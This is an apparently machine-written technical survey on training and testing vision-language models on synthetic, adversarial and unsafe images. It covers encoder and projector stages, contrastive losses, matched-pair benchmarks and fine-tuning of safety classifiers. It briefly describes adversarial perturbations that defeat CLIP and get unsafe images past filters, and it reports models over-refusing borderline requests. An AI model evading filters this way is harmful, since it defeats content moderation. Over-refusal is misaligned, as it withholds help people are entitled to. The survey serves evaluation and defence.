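# Training vision-language models on AI-generated, adversarial and risky images: contrastive learning, adversarial training and pre-training

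## How vision-language models are trained and where new content can enter

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and either answers in text, as chatbots that accept photographs do, or scores how well the image and text match. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, only scores matches. It turns an image and a caption each into a list of numbers (a vector), and its training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. Many chatbots use the part of CLIP, or of a closely related model, that turns images into vectors, so they tend to share that part's weaknesses.

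Developers trained early vision-language models mostly on photographs and other human-made pictures. Vision-language models now also receive AI-generated pictures, pictures altered to deceive them, and violent, sexual or fraudulent material. One remedy is to add such pictures to the training data. But a model has several parts and is trained in several stages, and a picture added at one stage may change only one of the parts.

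### From pixels to an answer

Most current models consist of a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors; a projector, which converts those vectors into a form the language model can use; and the language model, which writes the answer. The parts differ greatly in size. In the largest version of Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, the encoder has roughly 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the whole model has 235 billion, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The projector is a small two-layer network.

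*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes how ZAYA1-VL-8B, a compact open model, processes an image. The encoder cuts a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels into 32 rows of 32 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each of the 1,024 patches. The projector then merges every two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one, which leaves 256, and converts these to the format of the language model's word vectors. The language model receives the 256 vectors in one sequence with the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the user's question and produces the answer one token at a time.

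The language model never receives the pixels, so if the encoder discards the faint texture that identifies an image as generated, training the later components cannot recover it. Qwen3-VL reduces this limitation a little by also feeding vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder into the first layers of the language model, but it still depends on what the encoder preserves at those levels.

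Some new models depart from this plan. Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and some recent models have no encoder at all. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared the designs using equal total compute, with language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. An encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pre-trained one. Models without an encoder did worse on questions about images, even when the researchers enlarged the language model by as many parameters as the encoder would have had. Because the newer designs have no separate encoder stage, new content has to be added during joint training.

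### The stages of training

Shapourian and colleagues describe the usual order of training as encoder pre-training, projector alignment, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers add a long joint pre-training stage between alignment and instruction tuning.

Encoders are pre-trained on very large numbers of image-caption pairs. SigLIP 2, the encoder family that Qwen3-VL builds on, went through 40 billion pairs, according to Brown and colleagues. Most developers therefore take a finished encoder, though some train it further before connecting it to a language model. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Keye-VL's developers did this with a SigLIP encoder to adapt it to their own data.

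During alignment, the trainers adjust only the projector and freeze the encoder and the language model, leaving their parameters unchanged. For Qwen3-VL, this stage used 67 billion tokens, mostly captions and images of text. Alignment can also be the only visual training. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes training only a projector of about 50 million parameters for language models as large as GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion parameters.

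Joint pre-training then updates all the parts. Qwen3-VL was trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens in three rounds, with plain text mixed in to preserve its language ability. The size of the updates can differ between parts. The recipe in *GroundingPI* (2026) set the learning rate, which scales each update, ten times lower for the encoder and projector than for the language model.

From alignment onwards the training objective is normally the one that language models use. With $v$ for the image vectors, $x$ for the question and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the correct answer, the trainers minimise

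$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}).$$

The training loss is summed only over text tokens, so an image affects the parameters only through the text that follows it. Training on generated images with ordinary captions therefore teaches the model to caption such images, but does little to teach it to mention that they are generated.

Instruction tuning applies the same objective to questions paired with good answers, which turns a model that continues text into one that responds to requests. In preference training and reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that people prefer or that score well on an automatic check. *Youtu-VL* (2026) first rewarded locating and counting objects, then solving science and mathematics problems, and finally answering general questions about images. A developer could reward correct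 judgments about a violent picture or a picture's origin in the same way.

Trainers often leave the encoder unchanged in these late stages. *Read Before You Use* (2026) applied fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to two versions of Qwen3-VL, updating only small add-on matrices inside the language model throughout. This takes less compute and preserves what the encoder already does well, but it also leaves the encoder's weaknesses uncorrected.

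Pre-training data already contains some of the difficult content, though developers deliberately remove some of it. Qwen3-VL's developers ran web documents through a classifier and dropped the categories they considered harmful or of low value. The makers of *LAION-400M* (2021), an open collection of image-caption pairs, used CLIP to filter out illegal material. Synthetic images, by contrast, enter the data unplanned. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, counted web addresses from two image-generation sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found that the number rose rapidly from 2023 on.

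### The CLIP loss

Encoder pre-training usually relies on contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of matching items together and pushes those of other items apart. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. For CLIP, the trainers draw a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions and compute the similarity $s_{ik}$ between image $i$ and caption $k$, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. *VeCLIP* (2023) writes the loss over images in this form:

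$$L_I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among all those in the batch. A second loss, $L_T$, is computed the same way for matching each caption to its image, with $s_{ki}$ in place of $s_{ik}$ in the denominator. The total loss is the average of the two, $L = (L_I + L_T)/2$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. It starts at 0.07 and falls during training to a minimum of 0.01. Every CLIP model examined in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) had ended training at exactly that minimum.

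Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 to a wrong one. These are realistic values. The makers of LAION-400M dropped pairs below 0.30, and the captions in the *Moonworks Lunara Aesthetic Dataset* (2026) have a mean of 0.317 with a standard deviation of only 0.025. At temperature 0.01 the similarities become 30 and 25, and the probability of the right caption is

$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{25}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5}} \approx 0.993.$$

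If the similarity of the right caption falls from 0.30 to 0.26 while the wrong caption stays at 0.25, the probability of the right caption drops to 0.73. At 0.24 it is 0.27, and the model prefers the wrong caption. Because a shift of 0.06 can reverse the result, an encoder that places generated images slightly away from where it places photographs can match them to the wrong captions, and an attacker does not have to move an image's vector far. At the initial temperature of 0.07, similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 would have given the right caption a probability of only 0.67.

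Pairs that the model already separates easily contribute almost nothing to training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the right caption's similarity has size $(1-p)/\tau$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that caption. The gradient is about 0.67 when $p$ is 0.993 and about 27 when $p$ is 0.73, which is about forty times as large.

*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* introduced the main alternative in 2023, a loss that classifies each image-caption pair as matching or not, independently of the rest of the batch. SigLIP is named after this loss. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) added captioning and training on images alone to the original objective.

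### Synthetic, adversarial and risky images

Synthetic, adversarial and risky images are easy to confuse because one picture can be all three. A synthetic image is one that a generative model made. The term describes only the image's origin; a generated picture of a teapot, for example, is neither harmful nor deceptive.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model produce a wrong output. Typically, the attacker changes each pixel by a small computed amount within a limit called the perturbation budget, written ε. With a budget of 4/255, no pixel value moves by more than 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change people seldom notice. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Double Visual Defense* that attacks within this budget reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's original CLIP on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, from 76.6% to zero.

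Risky content is whatever a safety policy restricts, which sometimes depends on how a picture is used. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, mention customers who allegedly sent shops AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to obtain refunds. A wholly generated picture of a bruised peach is inoffensive in itself, but in a refund claim it is both synthetic and fraudulent. A photograph of a real assault, with computed noise added to get it past a filter, is risky and adversarial but not synthetic. Training data for one combination may do little for another. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) notes that detection systems are limited on content that differs from their training data.

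### Four goals

A trainer who adds such pictures may be after any of four things:

1. The model should understand a synthetic image as well as it understands a photograph.
2. It should recognise that the image is synthetic.
3. It should judge risky content correctly, which includes leaving harmless pictures alone.
4. It should resist deliberate alteration and answer as it would have answered for the original.

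The first two goals conflict. To understand images, a model should produce nearly the same vectors for a photograph and a generated copy of the same scene, but those vectors have to differ in some way for it to recognize which image was generated.

Tan and colleagues showed that models that do well on general vision tasks can still fail to recognise AI-generated images. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had six image generators produce a counterpart of each. Then they asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B whether each picture was real. All four ranked near the top of a public vision leaderboard at the time. On average, they identified only 5.9% of the pictures from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image as fake. Qwen3-VL identified 1.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro, from the same company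 as the generator, identified 7.0%. None of the models called a real photograph fake, but this is weak evidence of skill, because a model that calls almost everything real will get the real pictures right. The study did not test whether the models understood the same pictures, so the evidence that they understand images well comes only from the leaderboard.

Good understanding of what an image shows may even mislead a model about whether the image is AI-generated. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) includes a generated picture of the pope with a rainbow flag, which the vision-language models identified as synthetic and three specialised detectors missed. For a plausible scene showing former President Biden, the detectors were right and the vision-language models were wrong. These cases are hand-picked, but they fit the idea that vision-language models rely mostly on whether a scene is plausible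 and little on the traces that a generator leaves.

Those traces may well survive the encoder. Zhou and colleagues froze several encoders and trained only a linear classifier on their vectors, using pictures from a single old generator. On four collections of images from social media and internet forums, the classifier averaged 61.0% with the first SigLIP and 82.2% with SigLIP 2. The researchers attribute such gains to synthetic images in the newer pre-training data, but they ran no controlled pre-training experiment. Qwen3-VL builds on SigLIP 2 and still missed nearly all of Gemini-3-Pro-Image's output. Newer generators may leave fainter traces, or the information may reach a language model that was never trained to use it. In the second case, adding labelled examples late in training could help without any change to the encoder.

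The projector can also cause errors. *AIGCs Confuse AI Too* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) linked it to some of the extra errors that older models made on synthetic images. The table shows which parts of the model each training stage changes. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model in its current state, can be used at more than one of these stages.

| Part that changes | Stage | Form of the new content | Example |
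|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Encoder pre-training, or its continuation | Images with captions | *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report*; altered images in Wang and colleagues |
| Projector | Alignment | Images with captions or conversations | *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* |
| Language model | Instruction tuning, preference or reinforcement training | Questions with correct answers, or rewards for the model's own answers | *Read Before You Use* |
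| All three | Joint pre-training, or instruction tuning with nothing frozen | Web documents, captions, questions and answers | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |

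## Testing what a model gets wrong on AI-generated and risky images

A developer has to know which of the four goals the model misses before choosing a stage to train, because different faults can produce the same wrong answer. Suppose a moderation model approves a generated picture of a man holding a knife to someone's throat. The model may have missed the knife because the picture is synthetic, or it may miss knives in photographs too. It may have detected the knife but misapplied the policy. Or someone may have altered the pixels to get the picture approved. More synthetic training images would help in the first case but probably do little in the others.

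### Why unmatched comparisons mislead

The obvious test is to compare a model's error rates on photographs and generated images. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from six vision-language models to 1,500 questions, half of them about AI-generated images. They marked every hallucination, meaning a word that contradicts the picture or that nothing in it supports. At least one appeared in 58.04% of the answers about AI-generated images and in 56.07% of the rest. But the two halves contain different mixes of questions, so the two-point difference may have nothing to do with whether the images were AI-generated. Easier questions about the generated images could also be hiding a larger effect.

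Synthetic and real test images can also differ in the scenes they show. *What's in Common?* (2025) found synthetic images generally harder than real ones, but its synthetic scenes included green marble backgrounds and a rubber duck as big as a remote control. A model might do just as badly on a photograph of such a scene. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), models had lower agreement scores on 50 synthetic city scenes than on 50 photographs, but the two sets also showed different places.

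File format is the main pitfall in testing whether a model can recognise a generated image. *Mirage* (2025) left a well-known detector, DIRE, out of its comparison because all the real images in DIRE's training data were JPEG-compressed and the fakes were not. A detector trained on such data can learn to recognise compression instead of signs of generation. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) measured the effect of format by testing detectors on 16 pairings of formats for the real and generated images. It reported AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real image, so 50% is chance. The detector NPR averaged 48.6% and fell to 13.2% in its worst pairing, where it usually gave the real image the higher "fake" score. The detector with the best average, 89.0%, still dropped to 70.3% in one pairing.

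### Building matched pairs

A matched pair removes most of these differences. It consists of a real image and a synthetic one with nearly the same content, so the tester can ask the same question about both. Gao and colleagues built theirs in 2024 as follows:

1. Caption the photograph. They used GPT-4V, whose captions sometimes mentioned objects that were not there, omitted some that were, and ran past the length that the image generator could read.
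2. Correct the caption. GPT-3.5 rewrote it with the help of human annotations of which objects the photograph shows, how many there are and how they relate, and shortened it.
3. Generate many candidates. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced a set of images from the corrected caption, each from a different random seed.
4. Filter for content. A segmentation tool, which outlines and names the objects in an image, processed each candidate, and the researchers discarded those with extra or missing objects.
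5. Filter for similarity. They kept candidates that looked like the photograph according to DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images seem to people, and that fitted the annotations according to CLIP.

A tester should also save both images at the same size and in the same format. People should check that the original answers still hold for the new image, because the filters cannot guarantee this.

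Pairing also makes the measurement more precise. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each about a photograph and its synthetic counterpart. It gets $b = 90$ right only on the photograph and $c = 40$ right only on the synthetic image. The accuracy gap is $(b-c)/n$, or 5 points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 1.1 \text{ points}.$$

If the model scored 90% and 85% on two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions, the gap would still be 5 points, but its standard error would be about 1.5 points. The 90 questions the model got right only on the photograph are also the ones worth checking by hand.

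### The gap in 2024

Gao and colleagues remade two test sets this way. POPE has 500 images and 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. AMBER has 1,004 images, with questions about the existence, attributes and relations of objects, and the model also describes each image freely. The results are dated, since the models are from 2023 and the generator is from 2022, but nobody had measured the effect so carefully before. The table gives the overall AMBER score and the accuracy on POPE's random split, where the absent objects are chosen at random.

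| Model | POPE, real | POPE, synthetic | AMBER, real | AMBER, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 70.00 | 66.70 | 68.62 | 63.46 |
| mPLUG-Owl (7B) | 60.20 | 58.90 | 54.54 | 53.53 |
| LLaVA-v1 (7B) | 62.47 | 60.10 | 69.41 | 62.84 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 90.00 | 84.37 | 83.44 | 79.17 |
| Qwen-VL (13B) | 86.07 | 78.37 | 86.79 | 83.00 |

Accuracy also fell for all five models on POPE's two harder splits, which ask about common objects and about objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The drops were small for mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA-v1, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because both models answered yes to more than 80% of the questions and their accuracy was already low.

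The researchers describe the effect as extra hallucination, but on POPE the better models mostly missed objects that were present. Half of the questions concern present objects, so a model with accuracy $a$ and a share $y$ of yes answers finds a fraction $a + y - 0.5$ of the present objects and wrongly affirms a fraction $y - a + 0.5$ of the absent ones. LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to 51.20% of the questions on photographs and 45.17% on synthetic images. It therefore found 91.2% of the present objects in photographs but only 79.5% in synthetic images, while it wrongly affirmed about 11% of the absent objects in both. Qwen-VL shows the same pattern. A possible explanation is that some objects were missing from the generated images, or drawn too badly to recognise, despite the filters.

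Errors in free descriptions are harder to explain away like that. Of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned, 7.2% were not in the picture when it described photographs, compared with 12.1% for synthetic images. Qwen-VL's share rose from 6.8% to 10.0%. The gap persisted with prompts for both brief and detailed captions, and at every sampling temperature tested.

Some models did better on synthetic images. LLaVA-v1's accuracy on relations between objects rose from 52.4% to 61.9%, and Qwen-VL's accuracy on AMBER's existence questions rose from 82.5% to 87.4%. Gao and colleagues attribute Qwen-VL's gain to the model saying no more often, which raises its score because all of those questions ask about absent objects. But MiniGPT-4 (13B) lost 22.6 points on the same questions, so synthetic images did not make every model more inclined to say no.

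To find the cause, the researchers compared models with different projectors. In the version of MiniGPT-4 with a Q-Former, a module that condenses the encoder's output into a small set of vectors, the vectors of a photograph and its synthetic counterpart were further apart than in the version without one, and the hallucination gap was larger. Among versions of LLaVA, the gap was 6.41 points with a single-layer projector and 4.35 with a multi-layer one. But the versions also used different language models (Vicuna in one, LLaMA 2 in the other), so the comparisons suggest that the projector matters without establishing it as the cause.

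### Newer generators

*BLEnD-Vis* (2025), the closest repeat of this comparison with newer generators, suggests that much of the gap between photographs and AI-generated images has closed. It tests knowledge of everyday life in 16 regions, such as which dish is common where. For 100 facts, it compares a photograph from the web, an image from Gemini 2.0 Flash and an image from the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three models averaged 76.3% on the photographs, 55.0% on the Gemini 2.0 images and 74.7% on the Gemini 2.5 images. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the strongest of the three, scored 83%, 63% and 81%.

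The remaining 1.7 points amount to five answers out of 300, which could easily be due to chance. Faulty images may also explain them, since human checkers judged that 5.4% of a sample of the Gemini 2.5 images failed to show the intended thing. That check did not cover the Gemini 2.0 images, so the 21-point drop could mean that the older generator drew the dishes wrongly, that its pictures confused the models, or both. The images also match the photographs only in subject, not in composition, so the comparison is looser than the one in 2024. Still, a developer who assumes that a 2026 model misunderstands the output of a 2026 generator should measure the gap before training against it, because training against a gap that has closed wastes compute and may harm the model's performance on photographs.

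### Recognising that an image is synthetic

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) used 70 real portraits and 140 AI-generated portraits of the same people, made in July 2025. In the tests, 19 models were each given four labelled examples, then classified 198 images one at a time and stated their confidence. The study gave 1,667 adults the same task. The best models detected the fakes more accurately than young adults did, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. This matters because a platform can use a model's confidence to decide which cases go to a human reviewer.

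A model's accuracy on images from one generator is a poor guide to its accuracy on images from another. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six models on faces from seven generators. GPT-5.2 did best, with a mean accuracy of 78.8%, but the six averaged only 50.4% on images from Gemini 3. Tan and colleagues' much lower figure for Gemini-3-Pro-Image came from different subjects and prompts, so the two are not comparable. Both studies show why a test should report results for each generator separately, along with the share of real images that the model wrongly calls fake.

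### UnsafeBench

Judging risky content needs a test that labels images by both origin and safety. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) was the first large one. It uses 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. The researchers used 158 keywords drawn from these categories to search LAION-5B, a collection of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. Three of the researchers labelled the results. After discarding unclear images, the team had 10,146 left, of which 4,048 were unsafe. The annotators' agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which limits how precisely anyone can score a model on this set.

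They tested five conventional classifiers (Q16, MultiHeaded, SD_Filter, NSFW_Detector and NudeNet) and three vision-language models (LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V). They scored each one by F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that the model flags. GPT-4V had the highest overall score, 0.709. On sexual content, the three filters built to detect it scored lower on AI-generated images than on real ones: SD_Filter fell from 0.833 to 0.727, NSFW_Detector from 0.783 to 0.678 and NudeNet from 0.650 to 0.596. MultiHeaded, whose makers had trained it on AI-generated images, rose from 0.692 to 0.815.

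Among the vision-language models, GPT-4V had nearly the same F1 score on real images (0.712) and generated ones (0.707), while InstructBLIP rose from 0.520 to 0.589 and LLaVA from 0.426 to 0.634. Part of that rise comes from the larger share of unsafe images in the generated set (44%, against 36% in the real set), because F1 increases with that share. A program that flagged every image as unsafe would score 0.53 on the real images and 0.61 on the generated ones. GPT-4V's scores in individual categories changed much more than its overall score, falling from 0.827 to 0.422 on deception and from 0.556 to 0.254 on hate, and rising from 0.605 to 0.909 on politics.

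These comparisons are unmatched, so Qu and colleagues added a small controlled one. They had noticed that many of the misclassified AI-generated images were in an artistic style and many were grids of smaller pictures. They took 40 real unsafe images that Q16, NSFW_Detector or NudeNet classified correctly, repainted them as oil paintings at six style strengths, and rearranged them into grids of three sizes. They then removed the cases where the repainting had changed the content. Accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger and the grids finer. This is the study's best evidence that something about the look of generated images misleads classifiers trained on photographs, though both features were more typical of that time's image generators than of today's photorealistic ones.

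Changing the prompt fixed some errors without training. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when asked only to classify the image as safe or unsafe. Adding category definitions raised the score to 0.68, and telling the model to set aside its own definition of unsafe raised it to 0.71. For hate, GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless images and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones, so stricter instructions alone would not have helped.

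The researchers then trained a detector, PerspectiveVision, by adding small matrices to LLaVA and fine-tuning it on 80% of the labelled images. The prompt lists the categories that count as unsafe, and the model answers whether the image is safe and, if not, which category it falls under. To keep the model from memorising the list, they shuffled the categories and dropped some irrelevant ones at random. They also trained it to answer "safe" when the list left out an unsafe image's category, so that it would learn to apply the list it was given.

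PerspectiveVision reached an F1 of 0.844 on the remaining 20% of the images, against 0.717 for GPT-4V. On five outside datasets, the two scored almost the same (0.836 and 0.830). Linear classifiers on CLIP's vectors, a much simpler method, did best on the remaining 20% (0.859) but worst on the outside datasets (0.752). PerspectiveVision's clearest gain over GPT-4V on outside data was on a set of 800 AI-generated images (0.675 against 0.577). Qu and colleagues credit the AI-generated training images, but because GPT-4V is a different model, the fair comparison would have been with a version of PerspectiveVision trained without those images.

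Fine-tuning also improved robustness to altered images. The researchers perturbed images that each model had classified correctly, changing no pixel by more than 1% of its range. Averaged over random noise and three attacks, the original LLaVA stayed correct on 72.5% of the real images and 66.6% of the generated ones. PerspectiveVision stayed correct on 95.2% of its test images, even though its training included no adversarial examples.

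Scores on UnsafeBench have changed little since. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested newer safety models on 2,037 UnsafeBench images and reported F1 scores of 0.752 for Shieldstral, 0.818 for GR-Omni and 0.847 for the researchers' own PerceptGuard. Qwen3-Omni, a general model, scored 0.233.

### Pairs that differ only in the risk

An overall score does not show which part of an image the model reacted to. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, applied the idea of matched pairs to safety. They started with unsafe images, each with a written reason it was unsafe. GPT-4o turned the reason into a short editing instruction, such as removing a weapon, and an image editor produced several versions. GPT-4o then answered roughly five yes-or-no questions about each version to check that the unsafe feature was gone and everything else was unchanged. This check rejected 72% of the edits,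 and people rejected 23% of those that passed, leaving 1,510 pairs.

Most of the models tested did a few points worse on these pairs than on ordinary safety images. GPT-4o's accuracy was 63.1% on the pairs and 68.1% on ordinary safety images, and it identified only 39.2% of the unsafe images. The most common error was to label both images safe. LLaVA 1.5 also made errors more often when its CLIP encoder gave the two images similar vectors, which suggests that the encoder is one source of the problem.

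The safe image in each pair is always the edited one, so a model trained on these pairs could learn that traces of editing mean "safe" and pass unsafe images that have been edited. Adding copies of the unsafe images with a harmless detail edited would remove this shortcut and show whether editing alone changes a model's classification.

### Harm that neither the image nor the text shows alone

Some failures occur on real photographs. For *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) assembled 8,187 pairs of real photographs and text in 15 categories of harm. In one pair, the picture shows a rooftop and the text reads "I've always wondered what falling feels like"; together they suggest suicide. Human annotators graded the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline material touches on a harmful subject without malicious intent, as a history lesson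 might, and should get a helpful answer.

Models classified about 90% of cases correctly when the image, the text and their combination were all unsafe, but between 20% and 55% when a safe image and a safe text made an unsafe combination. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had graded both the image and the text correctly on their own. Because all the photographs are real, synthetic training images cannot fix these errors. In the other 66%, the model had misjudged the image, the text or both, so better reading of images or text would still help. Gemini 2.5, the best model in this comparison, had an F1 of 67.4 on images alone and 65.3 on combinations, while people scored 91.0 on combinations.

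Palaskar and colleagues also tried to correct the errors with prompts. Telling the model to assess the image, the text and then the combination raised GPT-4o's F1 from 45.8 to 54.4 but made Gemini 2.5 slightly worse. Telling Gemini 1.5 to be helpful cut its refusals of borderline requests from 62.4% to 10.4%, but also cut its refusals of unsafe ones from 90.8% to 53.9%. The same instruction made Qwen2.5-VL-32B worse on both, increasing its refusals of borderline requests and reducing its refusals of unsafe ones. A safety test therefore has to include harmless and borderline requests, because a model that refuses too much can score well on unsafe requests alone.

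### A test plan

The tester starts with photographs, because a model that fails on them has a general weakness that synthetic data will not fix. The tester then runs the same questions on matched synthetic images, asks about the images' origin, presents pairs of safe and unsafe images, and repeats a sample with adversarial changes. To locate the source of a performance gap, the tester can measure the distance between the vectors of the two images in a pair, after the encoder and again after the projector, and can train a linear classifier on the frozen encoder's vectors to check whether they contain the needed information. A clearer prompt is worth trying before any training.

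| Measurement | Result | Training it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions on photographs and matched synthetic images | Equally poor on both | More ordinary image data |
| | Worse on synthetic images, and the encoder's vectors differ within pairs | Contrastive training on matched images, or further pre-training of the encoder |
| | Worse on synthetic images, and the vectors diverge only after the projector | Projector alignment on both kinds of image |
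| "Real or generated?", with equal file formats | A linear classifier on the encoder's vectors succeeds, but the model's answers are wrong | Fine-tuning of the language model on labelled examples |
| | Both fail | Training that includes the encoder, with labelled images from recent generators |
| Pairs that differ only in the unsafe feature | The encoder separates the pair, but the model gives both the same verdict | Fine-tuning on labelled risky images and harmless counterparts |
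| | The encoder hardly separates the pair | Contrastive training that pushes the two apart |
| Safe images with safe text that are harmful together | Each part right, the combination wrong | Instruction tuning or reinforcement learning on combinations |
| Harmless and borderline requests | Frequent refusals | Fine-tuning on such requests with helpful answers |
| Originals and adversarially altered copies | High clean accuracy, low robust accuracy | Adversarial training |

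The tester should keep all these images, and every image from at least one generator, out of the training data. If several rows fail at once, the order of repair matters because a new encoder changes the vectors that the projector and the language model receive. Fine-tuning done before the encoder is replaced may have to be repeated.

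## Fine-tuning on labelled synthetic and risky images

Several faults in the test plan can be fixed by collecting images that the model gets wrong, labelling them, and training the model on them until it answers correctly. In recent studies this has taken between about a thousand and two million images, and at most a few days on a few dozen processors. Labelled fine-tuning is therefore the baseline, and a more elaborate method is worth using only if it does better than fine-tuning on similar images.

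### Three methods applied to one image

In *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025) asked LLaVA-7B, an open model from 2023, whether a picture of the Confederate flag was safe to view on social media. The model answered that it was, and misidentified the flag as the US national flag. The researchers then fine-tuned three copies of the model, each with a different method.

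Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a written answer for each image and question by minimising the loss $L_{\text{LM}}$ given earlier. Writing good answers by hand is expensive, and GPT-4V often refused to write them because the images were harmful. The researchers therefore filled in a template that gives a verdict, names the concept and calls it harmful or harmless. After training, the model labelled the image unsafe and correctly named the flag, but gave no explanation beyond the template.

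Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs two answers to each question, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. With $x$ for the image and question, $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the original, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

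where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. For the flag, the preferred answer was the template with the right verdict and the rejected answer was the same template with the opposite verdict. The trained model still called the picture safe and described the flag as a symbol of patriotism. One possible reason is that the loss compares only the two templates. A model can learn to rank one above the other and still favour its own longer answer, which is neither.

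Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, needs no written answers, only a way to score the ones the model produces. The researchers used a small text classifier as the scorer. It reads an answer and estimates whether the answer calls the image safe or unsafe. Training maximises the average of

$$\log c(y) + \gamma\,\ell(y) + \lambda H(\pi) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

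Here $c(y)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label given answer $y$. For example, $\log c(y)$ is −3.0 for an answer that calls the flag acceptable and has $c(y) = 0.05$, and −0.05 for one that calls it unacceptable and has $c(y) = 0.95$. The length bonus $\ell(y)$ keeps the model from converging on a bare "No", the entropy $H$ encourages varied answers, and the last term penalises drift from the original model. After this training, the model's output identified the flag, described it as unsafe for social media and linked it to racism and slavery.

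Newer studies mostly use a variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers earns 1 and the others 0, the advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the image, so GRPO needs images that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

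### Recognising a concept and judging it

To build a test set, Qu and colleagues split the category definitions in UnsafeBench into 75 concepts, such as "Swastika" and "Sexual Harassment". They used CLIP to retrieve the 50 closest unsafe images for each concept. Three experts then kept the 1,567 images that showed the concept they were retrieved for. The team tested eight models on recognition, which meant picking the concept out of four options, and on judgement, which meant classifying whether the image suited a general setting such as social media.

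LLaVA-7B picked the right concept for 93% of the images but called only 37% of them unsafe. Across the eight models, the share called unsafe ranged from 14% to 70%. When the researchers named the concept and showed a blank image instead, the range was 81% to 95%. The language models could evidently classify these concepts as unsafe from text but often failed to do so from images.

The recognition score is inflated, though, because the wrong options came from other categories, which makes guessing easier, and because the researchers left out the third of all responses in which a model refused or chose no option. All eight models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The distinction between recognising a concept and judging it still matters for training, because a model that recognises a concept but misjudges it does not need a new encoder.

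The researchers trained LLaVA-7B on 80% of the unsafe images and an equal number of everyday photographs from ImageNet. The table shows its accuracy on the remaining images, its average score on two tests of general ability, and its accuracy on two outside collections, SMID (morally good and bad scenes) and NSFW (sexual content).

| LLaVA-7B | Safe images | Unsafe images | General ability | SMID | NSFW |
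|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.962 | 0.510 | 0.708 | 0.674 | 0.958 |
| SFT | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.558 | 0.630 | 0.988 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.313 | 0.656 | 0.586 | 0.936 |
| PPO | 0.922 | 0.884 | 0.687 | 0.718 | 0.996 |

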